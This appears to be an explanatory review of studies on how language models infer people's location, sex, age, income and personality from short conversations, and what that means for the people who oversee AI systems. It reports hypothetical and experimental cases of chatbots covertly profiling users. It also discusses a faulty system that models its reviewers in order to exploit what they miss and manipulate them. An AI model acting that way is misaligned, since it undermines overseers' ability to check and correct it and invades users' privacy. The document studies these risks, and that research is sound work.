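# How language models infer personal traits from short conversations, and how many rounds it takes

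## What it means to infer traits from a conversation, and why overseers matter

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person that they did not state, from what they wrote. People do this whenever they guess where a stranger comes from by a turn of phrase. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it too, often from very little. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of a forum user who complains about an intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". When the researchers showed this comment to OpenAI's model GPT-4, it placed the writer in Melbourne. (The comment is synthetic. To protect real forum users, the researchers published invented examples that stay close to genuine ones.)

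In a hook turn, a driver who wants to go right pulls over to the left side of the intersection, waits for the lights to change, and then turns across all the other lanes. This keeps the middle of the road free for trams. Few places let cars do it, and Melbourne is the best known of them. The name also suggests Australia, because Australians say "hook turn" while the British say "two-stage turn". These clues make Melbourne much more likely than anywhere else, but they don't prove it, since cyclists make hook turns in many countries and Wellington marks them on some of its roads.

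Developers don't have to teach a model this skill deliberately. They train it on large amounts of text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the word that came next. That word depends partly on who is writing. Someone who has just written "hook turn" is more likely than most people to mention trams, and someone who writes "brekky" for breakfast is more likely to write "arvo" for afternoon. A model that picks up these links makes better predictions, so training strengthens them, even though nobody has labelled the writers by city. Plenty of the training text also says that Melbourne has hook turns, so the model can name the city when asked. A model's user model is whatever it represents internally about the person it is talking to.

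### Inference, disclosure and memorisation

Inference differs from disclosure, where the person states the trait. *Listening between the Lines* (Tigunova, Yates and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two sentences. "I work for Microsoft as a software engineer" discloses a job and an employer. "I write product code in Redmond" states neither, but Microsoft has its headquarters in Redmond, and most readers will infer the same job and employer.

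Tigunova and colleagues compared their neural network, which reads indirect cues, with a hypothetical detector that caught every mention of a personal attribute and, if a speaker mentioned several values, always picked the correct one. The detector still regularly did substantially worse than the network. So a rule against stating personal facts about oneself removes only part of what people reveal.

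Inference also differs from memorisation, in which a model repeats what it saw in a person's posts during training. Memorisation can expose only people who appear in the training data, whereas inference also works on a new message from someone who doesn't. Anyone who tests a model on old public posts has to rule out memorisation, or the score will mix the two abilities.

It also matters whether the model influenced the text. Passive inference uses text the model had no part in prompting, such as forum posts or old emails. In an adaptive interaction, the model chooses each message based on earlier replies. For example, a chatbot that had read about the hook turn could ask whether the tram would be quicker, and the answer might narrow the person's location from a city to a few suburbs. Staab and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which a chatbot openly performs a task such as giving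 travel advice while secretly trying to draw out personal information. Many everyday conversations fall between passive inference and this deliberate probing, because a chatbot's questions shape what people write even when it isn't seeking personal information. The natural unit for measuring all these conversations is the round, which consists of one message from the model and one reply from the person.

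### What a model might infer, and how to score it

The traits a model could infer fall into four groups, which differ mainly in how the answer can be checked. Demographic facts, such as location, age and income, have a true value that the person can confirm. Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). There is no comparable record of someone's personality, so studies normally treat the person's own questionnaire score as the truth. People's answers vary a little from one sitting to the next, so even a perfect judge of character would not match the scores exactly.

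Beliefs may be political, moral or about AI itself. Researchers learn them by asking people, who may change their minds or hide their real views. Identity means which individual is writing. The tester supplies a list of candidates or older text by the same person, and the model has to make the match. The groups also overlap, because attributes can reveal identity. Staab and colleagues point out that a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, are enough to uniquely identify half the US population.

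For categorical traits, the usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's first guess is right. If a model guesses Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, in that order, for a Melbourne writer, the answer is wrong under top-1 accuracy but would be right under top-3 accuracy, which accepts any of the first three guesses.

An accuracy figure means little without the base rate, which is how often you would be right if you always guessed the most common value. Tigunova and colleagues collected dialogue from film characters and sorted the characters by age, and 58.7% of them fell in the "adult" band, from 24 to 45. On that data, 60% accuracy would be barely better than guessing "adult" every time. If the task were to choose between fifty equally common professions, the base rate would be 2%, and 60% accuracy would be remarkable.

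Personality scores are numbers on a scale, so researchers use the correlation, written r, to measure how closely inferred scores follow measured ones. If a model's ratings of how outgoing people are rise in exact proportion to their questionnaire scores, r is 1. If the two are unrelated, r is 0. Values in between are easy to overrate, because the share of variation that the two sets of scores have in common is r squared, so a correlation of 0.40 corresponds to only 16%.

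The last measure is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely cities takes three such questions, so learning the city provides three bits. Unlike accuracy and correlation, bits put very different traits on one scale.

### Why overseers are a special case

Most research on attribute inference is about privacy, especially the worry that a stalker or an advertiser will profile members of the public. The risk is different for an overseer, a person who exchanges messages with an AI system and checks, corrects or approves what it does, such as a programmer who reviews code written by an AI agent. The overseer's judgement is there to stop bad work from going through, and this check becomes weaker if the system can tell which arguments that person finds convincing or which mistakes they tend to miss. An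 exploitable trait is a lasting feature of a person that makes a particular kind of influence more likely to work on them, such as a habit of deferring to anyone who sounds like an expert.

Some researchers have proposed avoiding the problem by building AI systems that have no information about people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* in 2019. They use "human models" to mean a system's internal representations of what people want, approve of or do. Their main argument concerns audits. Suppose developers want an AI system to design a mass transit network for a new city. They first test it on made-up cities, and its designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. They must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

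Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how much reviewers can trust a design that looks good depends on whether the system that produced it models humans. A system that doesn't model humans has no good way to aim for what merely looks right to them, so a good-looking design is decent evidence of a good one. If the system does model humans, its design may partly suit the reviewers' tastes instead of the passengers' needs. The reviewers can't easily tell, because they are checking the design with the same judgement it may have been made to suit. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's marks improve, they become a worse measure of what the student knows. They also put the point in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. An audit becomes less independent as the mutual information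 between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgement increases.

*Thoughts on Human Models* also raises a concern about bugs. If a slightly faulty system has a good psychological model of people, it can work out what its overseers will overlook and how they will react to its actions. The paper describes human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space". Without that model, the same faulty system would have a much harder time fooling anybody.

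A more specific version of the idea is called STEM AI. Its developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internals to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. Such a model could still be very valuable, for instance in working out how proteins fold. But it could not help researchers align later AI systems, because that work involves thinking about people.

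Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is unclear how to give a useful job to a system that knows nothing about what humans want. A transit network, for example, exists to serve humans. They also note that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them.

But the most important objection is that oversight itself teaches a system about people. If overseers only mark its results as right or wrong, their feedback can stay fairly impersonal. Under many safety plans, people would also comment on how the system reached its results, and those comments reveal a lot about how the commenters think. To keep the system ignorant of people, its developers might have to give up the close supervision that would catch it reasoning badly, which could well be worse than letting it learn about people.

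People who think overseers could eventually tell reliably whether a system is trying to inform them or manipulate them will want more oversight, while those who doubt it have a stronger reason to keep models of humans out of AI systems.

Whichever side is right, the amount of information that gets through matters. An overseer might write to a system that knows only physics, "can you redo the colour scale this arvo". The request is about a graph, but "colour" is a British or Australian spelling and "arvo" is a distinctly Australian word. Those clues would mean nothing, at least at first, to a system with no knowledge of people. Today's language models learn from human writing and already know a great deal about people in general, so the full proposal comes too late for them. Developers could still limit how much a model learns about the particular person checking its work.

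Results from ordinary users may not apply unchanged to overseers. Staab and colleagues studied posts from the discussion site Reddit, where people chat about their lives. An overseer mostly writes about a task, perhaps in a few clipped words, which ought to make them harder to read. But an overseer may also exchange messages with the same system for months and may belong to a small team. Identifying one reviewer in a team of 16 takes four bits of information, compared with about 20 bits for one person among a million.

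### Profiling before language models

Researchers were measuring how accurately age and gender could be inferred from writing well before chatbots made it easy. Argamon and colleagues could tell the gender of authors in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, about 80% of the time. Zhang and Zhang were right 72.1% of the time on short segments of blog posts.

From 2013 the field had a regular contest at PAN, a series of shared tasks in text analysis. PAN's *Author Profiling 2013* lists earlier work going back a decade, including a 2006 study of how age and gender affect blogging. Rangel, Rosso and colleagues report in *Overview of the author profiling task at PAN 2013* that 21 participants tried to identify the age and gender of anonymous writers that first year. The methods were simple by later standards. According to Tigunova and colleagues, the best PAN system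 was a linear classifier that used counts of words and short sequences of letters. Such a classifier can predict a trait only after someone has collected labelled examples of it.

A second line of work used behaviour on Facebook instead of writing. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues studied more than 58,000 users and the pages they had "liked". According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, Likes predicted sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes in over 80% of cases. That figure is hard to judge without the base rates, since most people in a sample will fall into the same category for some of these traits. Likes predicted the Big Five personality traits less well, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.43, so they explained roughly 8% to 18% of the variation.

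The best-known result came two years later, from Wu Youyou, Kosinski and David Stillwell in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). Their 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire and gave access to their Facebook Likes. Friends and relatives rated some of the volunteers on a 10-item version. The computer's judgements correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the judgements of Facebook friends.

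The researchers also worked out how many Likes the computer needed to overtake each kind of human judge. The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, a press release on the study, gives the numbers:

| Human judge | Likes needed to judge more accurately |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or roommate | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

An average user at the time had about 227 Likes, enough to beat the family but not the spouse.

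One of the study's peer reviewers was less impressed than the newspapers. In *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, a post on the blog of Hogan Assessments, which sells personality tests, the reviewer calculated that if you rate yourself above the median on a trait, your friends will guess so 74.5% of the time and the computer 78% of the time. Both figures are too high. They match a rule of thumb that adds half of the correlation r to 50%, but for scores that follow a bell curve, the correct share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or about 66% for the friends and 69% for the computer. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

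The same reviewer pointed out that the computer and the friends picked up largely different things. The friends' judgements still correlated with self-ratings at 0.42 after controlling for the computer's, and the computer's still correlated at 0.38 after controlling for the friends'. Likes are also a person's own statements of taste, so it isn't very surprising that they agree with that person's questionnaire answers.

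The table's 70 Likes to match a friend don't translate into 70 rounds of conversation, because a Like is a click on one item from a vast catalogue, while a reply might contain several clues or none. Tigunova and colleagues came closer to studying conversations in 2019. Some of their data came from short chats between crowdworkers playing assigned characters, with only three or four utterances per character. But they still had to train a separate model for each attribute.

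Language models removed that requirement. Staab and colleagues could ask off-the-shelf models about eight attributes at once without training them for the task, and anyone with access to a chatbot can do the same. The Facebook researchers had asked how many Likes it takes to know somebody as well as a friend does. For an overseer, the equivalent question is how many rounds of conversation a system would need to infer a given trait at a given accuracy.

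## Testing what a model infers about location, age, sex and income

Testing demographic inference requires five steps, each of which can change the score a great deal. Testers choose the attributes, find text by people whose attributes they know, remove passages where the writers state those attributes, ask a model to guess them, and compare its guesses with the truth and with the base rate.

Researchers must decide which answers to accept as well as which attributes to test. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asks the model Kimi to describe people from their conversations with a chatbot and gives it three age bands to choose from: 18 to 34, 35 to 54, and 55 or over. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Staab and colleagues accepted a specific age only if it fell within five years of the true one, which is much harder to get right by chance. The two scores would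 not be comparable even if both tests used the same model and the same people.

Text from people whose traits are known is the hardest thing to get, because people rarely include details such as their date of birth in online posts. Researchers can read the posts and work out the traits themselves, persuade people to fill in a survey and share their messages, or create fictional people.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes a prompt that places each person's text between two fixed instructions. Staab and colleagues also asked for the model's reasoning and for three guesses in order.

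For numerical traits such as age, the equivalent of the base rate is the error from always guessing the median. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports age guesses that were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 for always guessing the median. These guesses were made from numbers inside a model that had processed the text, rather than by asking the model. An average error of 6.56 years would be poor for a group of undergraduates, where guessing 20 for everyone would do better.

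### The Reddit experiment

Staab and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work copies. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with a total of 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, about 11 per person. The comments came from 381 forums that the researchers chose as likely to contain personal information. Most profiles had fewer than 4,000 characters of text.

The researchers then read every profile themselves, which took about 112 hours, and wrote down whatever they could work out about eight attributes. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for certainty and for hardness. In one example at hardness 1, the writer mentions having a master's degree. In another at hardness 4, someone in Switzerland mentions having to do "RS" before university. RS is the Swiss army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the writer is male. The researchers could look things up online at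 hardness levels 4 and 5 and could always see which forum a comment came from, while the models received only the comments.

GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest.

The results varied a lot by attribute. The last column of this table, calculated from the published figures, shows GPT-4's confirmed correct answers as a share of all 520 people.

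| Attribute | People with a confident label | GPT-4 right on those | Confirmed right, out of all 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | 52.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% | 38.5% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% | 29.0% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% | 18.1% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% | 15.0% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% | 4.8% |

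Staab and colleagues also give GPT-4's accuracy at each level of hardness for five of the attributes (location, age, occupation, place of birth and income). It was 85.0% at level 1, 78.2% at level 2, 77.9% at level 3, 84.2% at level 4 and 69.2% at level 5. The rise at level 4 makes sense, because those cases often depend on a fact that a person has to look up but a large model has already learned, such as the name of a local drink. The level 5 score means very little, since it comes from nine right answers out of 13.

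### What the 85.5% covers

With 520 people and eight attributes each, there were 4,160 personal details to infer. The human readers found an answer for 1,184 of them and kept the 1,066 they were at least fairly certain about. GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy therefore applies to about a quarter of the details, those that a human reader could already infer. Its confirmed correct answers come to about 912, or 22% of all 4,160.

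That 22% is a minimum, because GPT-4 may also have been right about many of the other people, for whom there was no known answer to check against. For income, the data show only that GPT-4 worked out the right band for at least 4.8% of people, so 62.5% is not the chance that a model could do this for a random Reddit user from 11 comments. For sex, the minimum is 52.5%, about what a coin toss would give.

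The labels may also be wrong, because people inferred them from the posts without asking the users. The researchers had a second person label about a quarter of the data, and the two readers agreed on 222 of 246 confident labels. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those 222, so some of its apparent errors were probably the readers' errors. But both readers can make the same mistake. If a woman writes in a way that most people associate with men, both may label her as a man, and a model that does the same is marked correct.

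In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) created SynthPAI, a collection of comments by invented Reddit users with attributes fixed in advance. When a person labelled the comments by reading them, the labels matched the true profile 83% of the time. Readers may do better on real posts, especially where they feel sure, but they are probably still wrong sometimes.

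A smaller test in Staab and colleagues' appendix avoids most of these problems. They gave GPT-4 data from the 2018 PAN contest, with 100 tweets from each of 1,900 authors. The dataset included each author's gender and had equal numbers of men and women, so the base rate was about 50%. GPT-4 was right 90.2% of the time. The best system in the original contest, which was trained for the task, scored 82.2% on a different sample. I trust the 90.2% more than the 97.8% in the table because it is based on every author, not just those a reader could classify.

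### Donated ChatGPT histories

Reddit comments also differ greatly from messages to an AI system. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid crowdworkers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and fill in a survey. After dropping people with ten messages or fewer, they had 1,057 users. All of them had answered the survey, which removes the coverage problem.

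Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, to flag messages in which people explicitly described themselves, with phrases such as "I am 25", "As a mother" or "As an Indian". They removed those messages, then gave the rest to the same model and asked it to guess each person's age bracket, sex and country.

They scored the guesses with F1, which combines two questions. Take the women. The model called 237 people women, and 181 of them were, so its precision was 181/237, or 0.76. There were 360 women in the group, so its recall was 181/360, or 0.50. The formula is

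F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.61 for women. F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't get a high score by naming only the few women it is sure about. The weighted F1 averages the scores for all the groups in proportion to their size.

The model's weighted F1 was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for sex and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. Weighted F1 makes these gaps look larger than they are in plain accuracy. For sex, always guessing "man" would be correct for 66% of this group, but the F1 of zero for women lowers the weighted average to 0.52. The model was correct for 76%, an improvement of ten percentage points.

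A conventional classifier trained on features such as word counts and sentence length predicted age almost as well as the language model, with an F1 of 0.48 compared with 0.51.

Country was the strongest result, but the filter probably left in many clues to it. The filter looked for self-descriptions, so a question about train times from Lahore would pass. The researchers also ran software that detects names of places and people, but they used it to count disclosures, not to remove messages. A filter of this kind also wouldn't hide the language someone writes in, and many Brazilians write in Portuguese.

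Income was harder to infer. Zaman and Garimella had survey answers on monthly income, in four bands, for 212 of the Indian users. The model reached an F1 of 0.56 from these users' ChatGPT messages and 0.62 from their Google searches. On sex it scored 0.88 in this group, compared with 0.76 in the larger group, but 174 of the 212 users were men. The model was right about 89% of the time, while always guessing "man" would have been right 82% of the time.

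### How much text the model needed

Zaman and Garimella repeated every guess with growing portions of each history, starting from the oldest messages. The table shows the share of people the model got right.

| | Always guessing the commonest | First 5% | First 25% | First 50% | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43.1% | 58.6% | 75.1% | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Sex | 65.9% | 72.8% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
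| Age bracket | 40.1% | 43.4% | 48.7% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

Most of the improvement in predicting sex came in the first twentieth of the history. Predictions of country improved quickly over the first quarter and slowly after that. Predictions of age started barely above the base rate and reached their ceiling, which was not very high, after about half the history.

These shares are hard to convert into rounds. The donors sent 1.24 million messages, an average of more than a thousand each, so 5% of an average history would be around fifty messages before filtering. But a few heavy users can raise an average a lot, and for someone with 20 messages, 5% is one message. I think a few dozen messages usually contain most of what this model could use to guess sex, but not most of what it could use to guess age.

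The study also measures how early in the history the model gave the right answer and kept giving it. For sex, the median was 5% of the history, the smallest portion tested. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that answers "man" by default is right about men from the first message and never has to change its answer. The model took longer for women, needing 36.7% of the history on average, compared with 21.1% for men.

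Which messages a model receives may matter more than how many. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that traces each guess to particular posts. The system turns each post into linked entries for the people, places and things in it, and records which post each entry came from. To guess someone's age, it retrieves the entries relevant to age, passes them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and lists the posts behind the answer.

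GraphProfiler was tested on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit histories in which users had declared their age or sex in a tag next to their username. After direct disclosures were filtered out, the test set had 208 users with about 450 comments each. GraphProfiler was right about age 80.8% of the time and about sex 88.5% of the time. It cited only about 3% of a typical user's posts, or roughly a dozen in a history of average length.

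When Khan and colleagues then gave the model only the cited posts, it was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts by the same people. Random guessing would get sex right about half the time, so the model presumably declined to answer in most cases when given random posts. How much a dozen comments reveal can therefore depend heavily on which comments they are. GraphProfiler chose the cited posts after going through the whole history, which a model in the middle of a conversation can't do.

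Longer conversations also contain more outright disclosures. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues found private data in 8% of 100,342 chatbot conversations that people had shared through public links. The rate was 2.5 times as high in conversations over 15,000 characters as in short ones, and 60% of the disclosures in longer conversations came in the last quarter of the conversation. Zaman and Garimella found no such build-up over whole histories, where the first half held 52.2% of the flagged messages. Both findings could be true if people disclose more as a conversation goes on but start the next one more guardedly, though neither study tested this. A test that uses only the opening of each conversation may miss much of what people disclose.

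### Invented users and newer models

Researchers can't easily share real people's posts, so many test on SynthPAI instead. To make it, Yukhymenko and colleagues had GPT-4 write 300 profiles, each with a matching writing style. Language models then wrote 7,823 comments as these characters in 103 discussion threads. In a test, 40 participants could tell the comments from real ones only 51.9% of the time.

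Comments can look realistic to a human without being a fair test of inference. The researchers told the models to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles without stating the facts. An invented 45-year-old accountant therefore keeps mentioning tax season, while much of what a real one writes could have come from any adult. The researchers also kept a label only if the reader's answer matched the profile. This left 1,110 of a possible 2,400 labels and removed the cases where the comments had led the reader to a wrong answer.

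Both choices should make the test easier, yet GPT-4 scored 76% on SynthPAI, about ten points below its score on real Reddit profiles. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to real people sometimes stating their age or location outright, which the invented users avoid. The two datasets are therefore biased in different directions, and similar scores on both wouldn't show that either score is accurate.

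SynthPAI is still useful for comparing models, since everyone can run the same test. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, compared GPT-4 with the newer GPT-5 using Staab and colleagues' prompt. GPT-5 did better on every attribute, but not by much:

| Attribute | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 in AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
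| Age | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Sex | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Income | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

The last column shows results for AutoProfiler, a system that Du and colleagues built. It reads ten comments at a time, adds to a running profile, and goes back to resolve contradictions. On these figures, this more careful reading helped much more than using a newer model did.

Khan and colleagues got a different result when they tested both methods on SynthPAI with GPT-4o. The single prompt scored 88.7% overall, compared with 88.3% for AutoProfiler and 86.7% for GraphProfiler. But they gave full credit for an age range that contained the true age, or for the right country when the label was a city. This can hide a real difference between the methods, because a vague answer gets as much credit as a precise one. I don't think anyone can say yet whether the elaborate systems are worth the added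 complexity.

On the long PANDORA histories, AutoProfiler's score fell to 57.0%, mostly because the software finished profiling only 144 of the 208 users and Khan and colleagues counted the missing answers as wrong. On the 143 users that every method completed, AutoProfiler scored 82.2% and the single prompt scored 94.8%. A test report should always include the number of people the system failed to answer for.

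### Other ways a test can go wrong

**Leftover disclosures** raise the score because the model can read a trait stated in the text instead of inferring it. Staab and colleagues didn't remove explicit statements for their main test, and 311 of their 1,184 labels (26%) were at hardness 1. A sharp drop in the score after the obvious clues are removed is a sign of this problem, and it happened at hardness 1 when Staab and colleagues anonymised the comments.

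Statements that reveal a trait outright are hard to filter out. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on over a million comments from PANDORA. Some of their best results came from forums about money, where people write things like "I'm a single male". They had also searched for promising pairs of forum and trait before the final test, which makes high scores more likely.

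Their main figure sounds much better than it is. For sex, being American and being under 25, the classifier's F1, averaged equally over the groups, was about 0.25 above the baseline of always guessing the most common answer. If two groups are equal in size, that baseline is 0.33, so a gain of 0.25 brings the score to 0.58, while tossing a coin gives 0.50. Their groups weren't always equal, so the real advantage over a coin toss may be larger.

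Obvious clues also hide the differences between models. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested how well models could infer people's ethnic and cultural background from résumés. Every model was right every time with the most obvious clues, but scores ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% with the faintest ones. When models had little evidence, they tended to name a group instead of saying they couldn't tell.

**Memorised comments** could have raised the Reddit scores, since the comments had been public for years. Staab and colleagues checked by showing the models the first part of 720 of the longer comments and asking them to continue each one. A model that had memorised a comment should have reproduced the ending. The close matches were text that appears all over the internet, such as well-known jokes, web addresses and a paragraph of law. They couldn't run the check on Anthropic's Claude models.

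This is decent evidence, but a model that can't reproduce a comment word for word could still have learned something about its author during training. A stronger check is to compare the model's scores on old public posts and on text written after training. If it scores much higher on the old posts, and they are no easier for a human reader, memorization is probably raising its scores. Private messages like the donated histories mostly avoid this problem.

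**Stereotyped guesses** are harder to spot because they are often right. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions: that technical topics indicate a man, technical skill a Westerner, fluent English an American, and modern interests a young person. The model took 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women. It gave the wrong country for a quarter of the Nigerians and almost half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the United States or Britain. It correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

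Overseers tend to write about technical work in fluent English, and a model that associates such writing with young American men would guess that most overseers fit that description. On a team made up mainly of young American men, it would score very well without having learned anything about the individual members.

Newer models can do this too. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer: a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. The boy had written formally about happiness as a concept with many interpretations. The 45-year-old had written about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right on average.

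Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76%, GPT-5.6 Sol 63%, Grok 4.5 35%, GPT-4o 25% and DeepSeek V4 23%. DeepSeek attributed the boy's answer to one of the adults nine times out of ten, and its average stated confidence across all the matches was 88%. When Lee asked for each writer's age without listing the three people, Claude Fable 5 got the boy's age right (to within three years, or with a range that included it) only 26% of the time, so a good part of its earlier success came from having only three options.

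Three texts are too few to estimate how often models misjudge people's ages, especially since Lee chose them to go against the stereotype. But they do show that a model can rely on a stereotype without it showing in the overall score, and that the model's confidence won't reveal it either. Researchers can detect it by reporting recall for each group separately. Zaman and Garimella's model correctly identified 89% of the men but 50% of the women, so a good part of its score on men came from guessing "man" too often.

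## Testing what a model infers about personality

Tests of personality inference compare a model's ratings with people's questionnaire answers about themselves, so a mismatch can come from errors in either. Nearly all use the Big Five personality traits. Psychologists identified these traits by asking people to rate themselves and each other on long lists of adjectives, then finding which ratings were correlated. For example, people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves energetic and assertive, so all three adjectives count towards extraversion.

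| Trait | People with high scores | People with low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curious, imaginative, fond of art | Practical, fond of the familiar |
| Conscientiousness | Organised, thorough, self-disciplined | Careless, inclined to put things off |
| Extraversion | Sociable, assertive, energetic | Reserved, quiet |
| Agreeableness | Trusting, helpful, modest | Critical, suspicious |
| Neuroticism | Anxious, moody, easily upset | Calm, hard to rattle |

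Each trait is a scale, and most people score near the middle. Some studies report emotional stability, which is neuroticism scored in reverse.

A personality questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements about themselves, often from 1 to 5, and averages their answers for each trait. One of the shortest, the BFI-10, has two statements per trait. For extraversion they are "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable". The first is scored in reverse, so an answer of 2 becomes a 4, and someone who answers 2 and then 5 scores 4.5. The BFI-2 has 60 statements, 12 for each trait.

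### How the questionnaire limits the correlation

Suppose someone's answer to one statement moves by a point because they are tired or read it differently. Their BFI-10 score for that trait moves by half a point, but their BFI-2 score moves by only a twelfth of a point. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and it lowers the correlation by a known amount:

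measured r = true r × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the model's scores)

The true r is what the correlation would be if neither the model's scores nor the questionnaire's had any random error. Even a model that judged everyone perfectly could not get a measured r above the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. Long questionnaires typically have a reliability of 0.8 to 0.9, which puts that ceiling at about 0.89 to 0.95, high enough that it hardly matters. The ceiling is lower for short questionnaires. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports reliabilities for the short BFI-10 among 518 people that ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness, which give ceilings of 0.66 and 0.83.

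Some researchers correct for this by dividing the measured correlation by the ceiling. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rate 1,214 Italian Facebook users from two years of their activity. The study's ten-item questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.32 for agreeableness. The correction raised the correlation for that trait from 0.14 to 0.24, and the one for openness from 0.20 to 0.31. The abstract gives the corrected figures without labelling them as corrected, so readers could easily compare them with uncorrected correlations from other abstracts.

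The correction can also overshoot. These reliabilities come from Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well people's answers to different statements about the same trait agree. Designers of very short questionnaires often pick two statements that cover different sides of a trait, so the answers won't agree very well even if everyone answers carefully. Giving the same people the questionnaire twice, a few weeks apart, is a better check of reliability.

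### Fifteen rounds with three chatbots

The clearest evidence on how the conversation affects the result comes from an experiment in February 2024. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, recruited 600 Americans online and included 566 in the final sample. Each person exchanged exactly 15 messages with a chatbot running on GPT-4. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about. Afterwards they rated the conversation and filled in the 60-item BFI-2.

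The researchers randomly gave the chatbot one of three instructions. In the assessment condition, they told it to have a natural conversation, get to know the user and rate their Big Five traits, but "under no circumstances" let them know about the rating. In the acquaintance condition, they told it to get to know the user and get a sense of their character, as if meeting them for the first time. In the assistant condition, they told it only "You are a helpful assistant."

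They also told about half of the users to talk as they would to a person they had just met, and the rest to use the chatbot as they would normally use ChatGPT. The correlations did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the table shows their averages.

| | Assessment | Acquaintance | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
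| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| **Mean** | **0.443** | **0.218** | **0.117** |

Peters and colleagues got these scores by giving each finished transcript back to GPT-4 and asking for a whole number from 1 to 5 on each trait. They did this three times and averaged the results. The same model scored every transcript with the same prompt, so the gap between the columns comes from the conversations themselves. A chatbot told to find out about personality asked questions whose answers revealed it.

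The differences between traits are much less certain than the differences between columns. Each of the six combinations of chatbot and user instruction had only about 94 people, so the margin of error on a small correlation is roughly 0.2 either way. In the assessment condition, the correlation for agreeableness was 0.47 with one user instruction and 0.25 with the other. In the assistant condition, the 95% interval excluded zero for only one of the ten correlations, although four passed the looser one-sided test that Peters and colleagues used.

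Users didn't seem to mind the assessment. On a 7-point scale, they rated the assessing chatbot 5.2 for naturalness, compared with 5.5 for the acquaintance chatbot and 4.6 for the assistant. The researchers found no consistent pattern of differences between the assessing and acquaintance chatbots across their six questions. The assistant scored highest on one question, the quality of its answers. If people can't tell a chatbot that is profiling them from one that is just being friendly, an overseer's impression of a conversation is a poor way to detect profiling.

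Of the three conditions, the assistant condition is the closest to an overseer's ordinary work, and GPT-4 inferred almost nothing about users' personalities there in 15 rounds. This is only partly reassuring, because the users were paid to chat and had no real task. Peters and colleagues suggest that people with a genuine need might reveal more about their lives. For example, an overseer who has spent all afternoon arguing with an AI system about a failed test may well show more of their temper than a crowdworker asking for a recipe.

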